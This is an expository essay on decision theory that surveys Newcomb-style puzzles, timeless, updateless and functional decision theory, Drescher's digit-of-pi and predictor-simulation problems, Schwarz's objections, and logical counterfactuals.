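| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The programs describe the same actual physical events and differ only in what would happen if S had a different output. In the second program, S1 would still take one box, so the large box would stay full and the agent should take both, as a two-boxer believes.

Dai replied that a real agent would care about many world programs and would work out from its inputs which ones it was in. For the puzzles, he assumed the predictor had given the agent good evidence about the problem's structure. Another reader argued that if two translations of a problem can give different payoffs, the problem must be underspecified. This reader also argued that the second program really describes a predictor who simulates someone else.

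Drescher answered that the physical situation was fully specified. He said that only the consequences of acts the agent doesn't perform were missing, and that a decision theory's job is to supply them. This seems right. No observation of the predictor's computer would show whether its copy of the program is "S" or "S1", because the two names refer to the same code. Drescher thought that the first program was correct but that somebody still had to explain why.

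The difficulty grows when the copies aren't exact. Two programs can use different methods and run on different machines but still give matching answers to some inputs. In a prisoner's dilemma between himself and Yudkowsky, Drescher thought both would run the same decision computation at some level of abstraction. But each cares about his own winnings, so neither is simply that computation. Drescher preferred to say that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too. This avoids a strange claim about personal identity but leaves open how abstract the shared computation may be.

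### Choosing a digit of pi

Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if, given what we already know, supposing an output for C lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher's problem shows that this definition is too broad.

It is the variant of the transparent boxes in which the large box is full if exactly one of two computations, D and E, comes out true. D is true if the agent would take one box on seeing the million. E is true if the *i*th digit of pi is zero, for some very large number *i* that the predictor picks. The agent can't calculate the digit, so it initially gives E a probability of 0.1. When it sees the million, it can reason as follows:

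1. The box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. If my computation's output is "one box", D is true, so E is false.
3. If its output is "both boxes", D is false, so E is true.
4. E therefore depends on my computation.

An agent that badly wanted the digit of pi to be zero would take both boxes to make it zero. This is absurd, since nobody has a choice about the digits of pi. An agent that cares only about money would go wrong too, because it would expect an extra $1,000 from taking both boxes.

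Dai's updateless agent avoids this. It works out what depends on its output before using the fact that the box is full. It compares the two possible responses to seeing the million, and takes both boxes if it sees that the box is empty.

| Response to seeing the million | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit isn't zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

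The agent takes one box. If it also valued a zero digit at $1 billion, this would add $100 million to both averages, so it would still take one box. But the calculation uses a world program with S inside the predictor, so it relies on the choice of variables that Drescher questioned.

The first of two repairs Yudkowsky considered for the timeless theory was to build a graph of which mathematical facts make others true. A reader who worked with causal graphs objected that such a graph would be infinite and full of loops, and that it was unclear what surgery on it would mean. Drescher added that if an agent had a reliable way to answer "what if" questions about mathematics, it could ask directly whether taking one box would lead to the million, and wouldn't need the rest of the theory.

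The second repair, which Yudkowsky preferred, treats mathematical facts learned by observation differently from those learned by reasoning. The agent knows only from seeing the box that exactly one of D and E is true, so it should draw the box as a common effect of both. If the agent then supposes a different output, D and the box change but E stays the same.

Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold. If a computer proves a theorem and prints the result, someone who reads the printout learns a mathematical fact by looking at paper. The universe itself could count as a computer, and then every observation would be the result of a calculation. Another reader described a more complicated game in which the agent needs a physical clue to learn both the result of a computation and its own best choice. An agent that couldn't reason from mathematics to the clue and back to mathematics would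 miss what it needed to know.

Yudkowsky admitted that the second repair looked ad hoc, but it helped with another case. In that case, a reliable predictor tells you that you and Agent X will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The predictor knew that the choices would match only because she had already worked out your choice. Cooperating would not change the paper, so you should defect. If you had instead compared two programs and proved that they must give the same output, without knowing what that output was, you would have a reason to cooperate.

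Some readers replied that it doesn't matter why the choices match. If they are certain to match, these readers said, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. But by the same reasoning, a careful pedestrian who crosses only when the road is clear would step out in order to clear it.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

In April 2010, Drescher proposed another problem, in which greater computing power leaves an agent worse off. The predictor in this version of Newcomb's problem has a fairly weak computer, and the agent knows her program and has a powerful one. The agent can do the following:

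1. It runs the predictor's program and finds out what she predicted.
2. The prediction is now a known result, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever it was.
3. It takes both boxes.

The predictor can't run the agent's whole program, but she can reason about it. She works out that an agent able to simulate her will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty. A less powerful agent that couldn't simulate her might take one box and get the million.

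This is awkward for all three theories. In the earlier cases, the prediction seemed to depend on the agent's computation. Here the agent finishes the predictor's computation before its own, so its choice seems to depend on the prediction. Ignoring its observations doesn't help, because it calculated the prediction rather than observed it. The agent would have to decide how to respond before doing some of the mathematics it can do, and it would need a rule for which mathematics to put off. Yudkowsky had already listed the "logical ordering of moves" among the open problems for his theory and Dai's.

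### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, partly through a case of blackmail. A blackmailer threatens to reveal something you have done, which would ruin you, unless you pay $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people respond, and you will never face a similar threat again. According to Schwarz, functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. He thinks this is insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

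His figures make the case less damaging than it looks. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the blackmailer threatens nearly everyone who would pay, paying costs about $1 on average. Refusing costs less than that only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. The functional agent would therefore also pay a less accurate blackmailer. If she is accurate enough, though, it would accept ruin to save $1, which is still hard to believe.

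One defender replied that a person facing the threat can't assume they are real. They might be a hypothetical version of themselves in the blackmailer's reasoning, and refusing would make that likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. As with the transparent boxes, the defender's reply is much weaker if the blackmailer just knows what kind of person they are and doesn't run a detailed simulation.

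Schwarz's other main case is about having children. You know that having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "don't have children", you would probably not exist. So according to the theory, you should have a child. A causal agent in your position doesn't have the child and is better off.

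A commenter objected that your father would have needed the same reason, and his father before him, so the story requires an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz replied that he didn't mean the connection to be certain, so the case involves no contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their agents do at least as well as others in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's own behaviour in that problem. Your existence depends on your father's behaviour, so they could exclude the case. Schwarz points out that causal theorists can then exclude Newcomb's problem, because on their view the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box.

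Schwarz would rather change what an agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride would refuse blackmail, and one that cared about its twin would cooperate with it in a prisoner's dilemma. This could be good advice for someone building a machine, but it doesn't explain what counts as a means to an end, since it gives the agent different ends. Schwarz also accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

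### Supposing something mathematically impossible

All three theories require the agent to suppose that a computation has an output it doesn't in fact have. If F returns "one box" for an input, then "F returns both boxes" is false in the same way as "123 × 456 = 56,089". A statement about what would be true if such a falsehood held is a logical counterfactual, or counterpossible. Schwarz raises three difficulties:

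- When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent did the same, it could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the large one full, empty, or containing a round square.
- The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies F's real output. If it is also certain of a different output, its beliefs break the laws of probability.
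- It is unclear whether F's outputs for other inputs stay the same. If they don't, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other problem.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) discusses a graph-based approach and a proof-search approach. The graph-based approach needs someone to decide which nodes depend on the agent's function, the decision Drescher asked about. The proof-search approach has to avoid the spurious proofs that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) presents logical counterfactuals as a promising research direction, not a finished method. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares later named the same gap as the main open question for functional decision theory.

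People do seem to reason sensibly about mathematical statements before they know whether the statements are true. Yudkowsky gives the example of mathematicians who said that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem when nobody had proved either. They found this informative, but they would have learned nothing from "if 2 = 1, Fermat's Last Theorem is true", which is just as valid in standard logic. This suggests that a theory of logical counterfactuals has something to describe. But the mathematicians didn't know whether the conjecture was true, whereas an agent may be able to work out its own output.

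Schwarz suggests avoiding the impossibility by having the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is possible even if false. This works well when a predictor has examined the agent, because her prediction then depends on what kind of agent it is. It works less well for an identical program on another planet that never had any contact with the agent. If the agent were different, that alone wouldn't make the other program different, so the designer would again need a rule connecting them.

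Nolan's account of impossible worlds, which Williamson and Sandgren used for bets on the laws of nature, might help with the first of Schwarz's difficulties. A world where one function has a different output and the rest of arithmetic looks normal could count as closer to ours than a world where everything is true. But the agent would also have to know whether, in the closest such world, every copy of its program gives the new output or only its own copy does. Drescher's two world programs correspond to these two answers, so a designer who adopted impossible worlds would still have to choose between them.
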